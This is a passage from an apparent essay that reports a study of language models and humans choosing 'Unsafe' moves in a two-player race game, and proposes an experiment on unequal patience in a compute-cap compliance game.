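Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player game. They compared 420 model histories, 60 from each of seven models, with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

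| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average without necessarily playing like a person. When the researchers grouped similar histories, human players appeared in all eleven groups, while most models were concentrated in a few. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's histories did not fit any group.

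The wording of the task also changed the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. After Pham and colleagues told it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

There is also some doubt about whether models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race in only 37% of cases and the expected payoff in 17%. The seven models in the comparison did not include this one and may do better. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

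These limits matter for studies of patience that tell one model to value the future less than another. Discounting requires a player to keep track of the game and compare expected payoffs at different dates. If a model can't do this, a change in its behavior might reflect only how it responds to the word "impatient".

### A test of unequal patience

Jackson and Yariv's experiment involved people with different discount factors, but one subject chose on behalf of the others, who could not bargain or retaliate. A better test would give two players in the same repeated game different chances of losing their future earnings. After each round, a lottery could decide whether a player's later points still count. Both players would keep playing whatever the result and learn it only at the end, so that the game would stay the same for both.

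An experiment could test the compute-cap game, in which each player needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep complying if the threat is to race forever after a breach. Suppose one player's points have a 90% chance of surviving each round and the other's have a 40% chance. The theory predicts that cooperation will fail because the less patient player will cheat, even though the pair's average of 65% is above the threshold. A second group could play with a 65% chance for both players, which would separate the effect of unequal patience from that of average patience.

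The same experiment could let some pairs negotiate unequal quotas or payments in instalments. If those terms restored cooperation between players with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the result would be much better evidence for using such terms in an AI agreement than the Montreal Protocol is.
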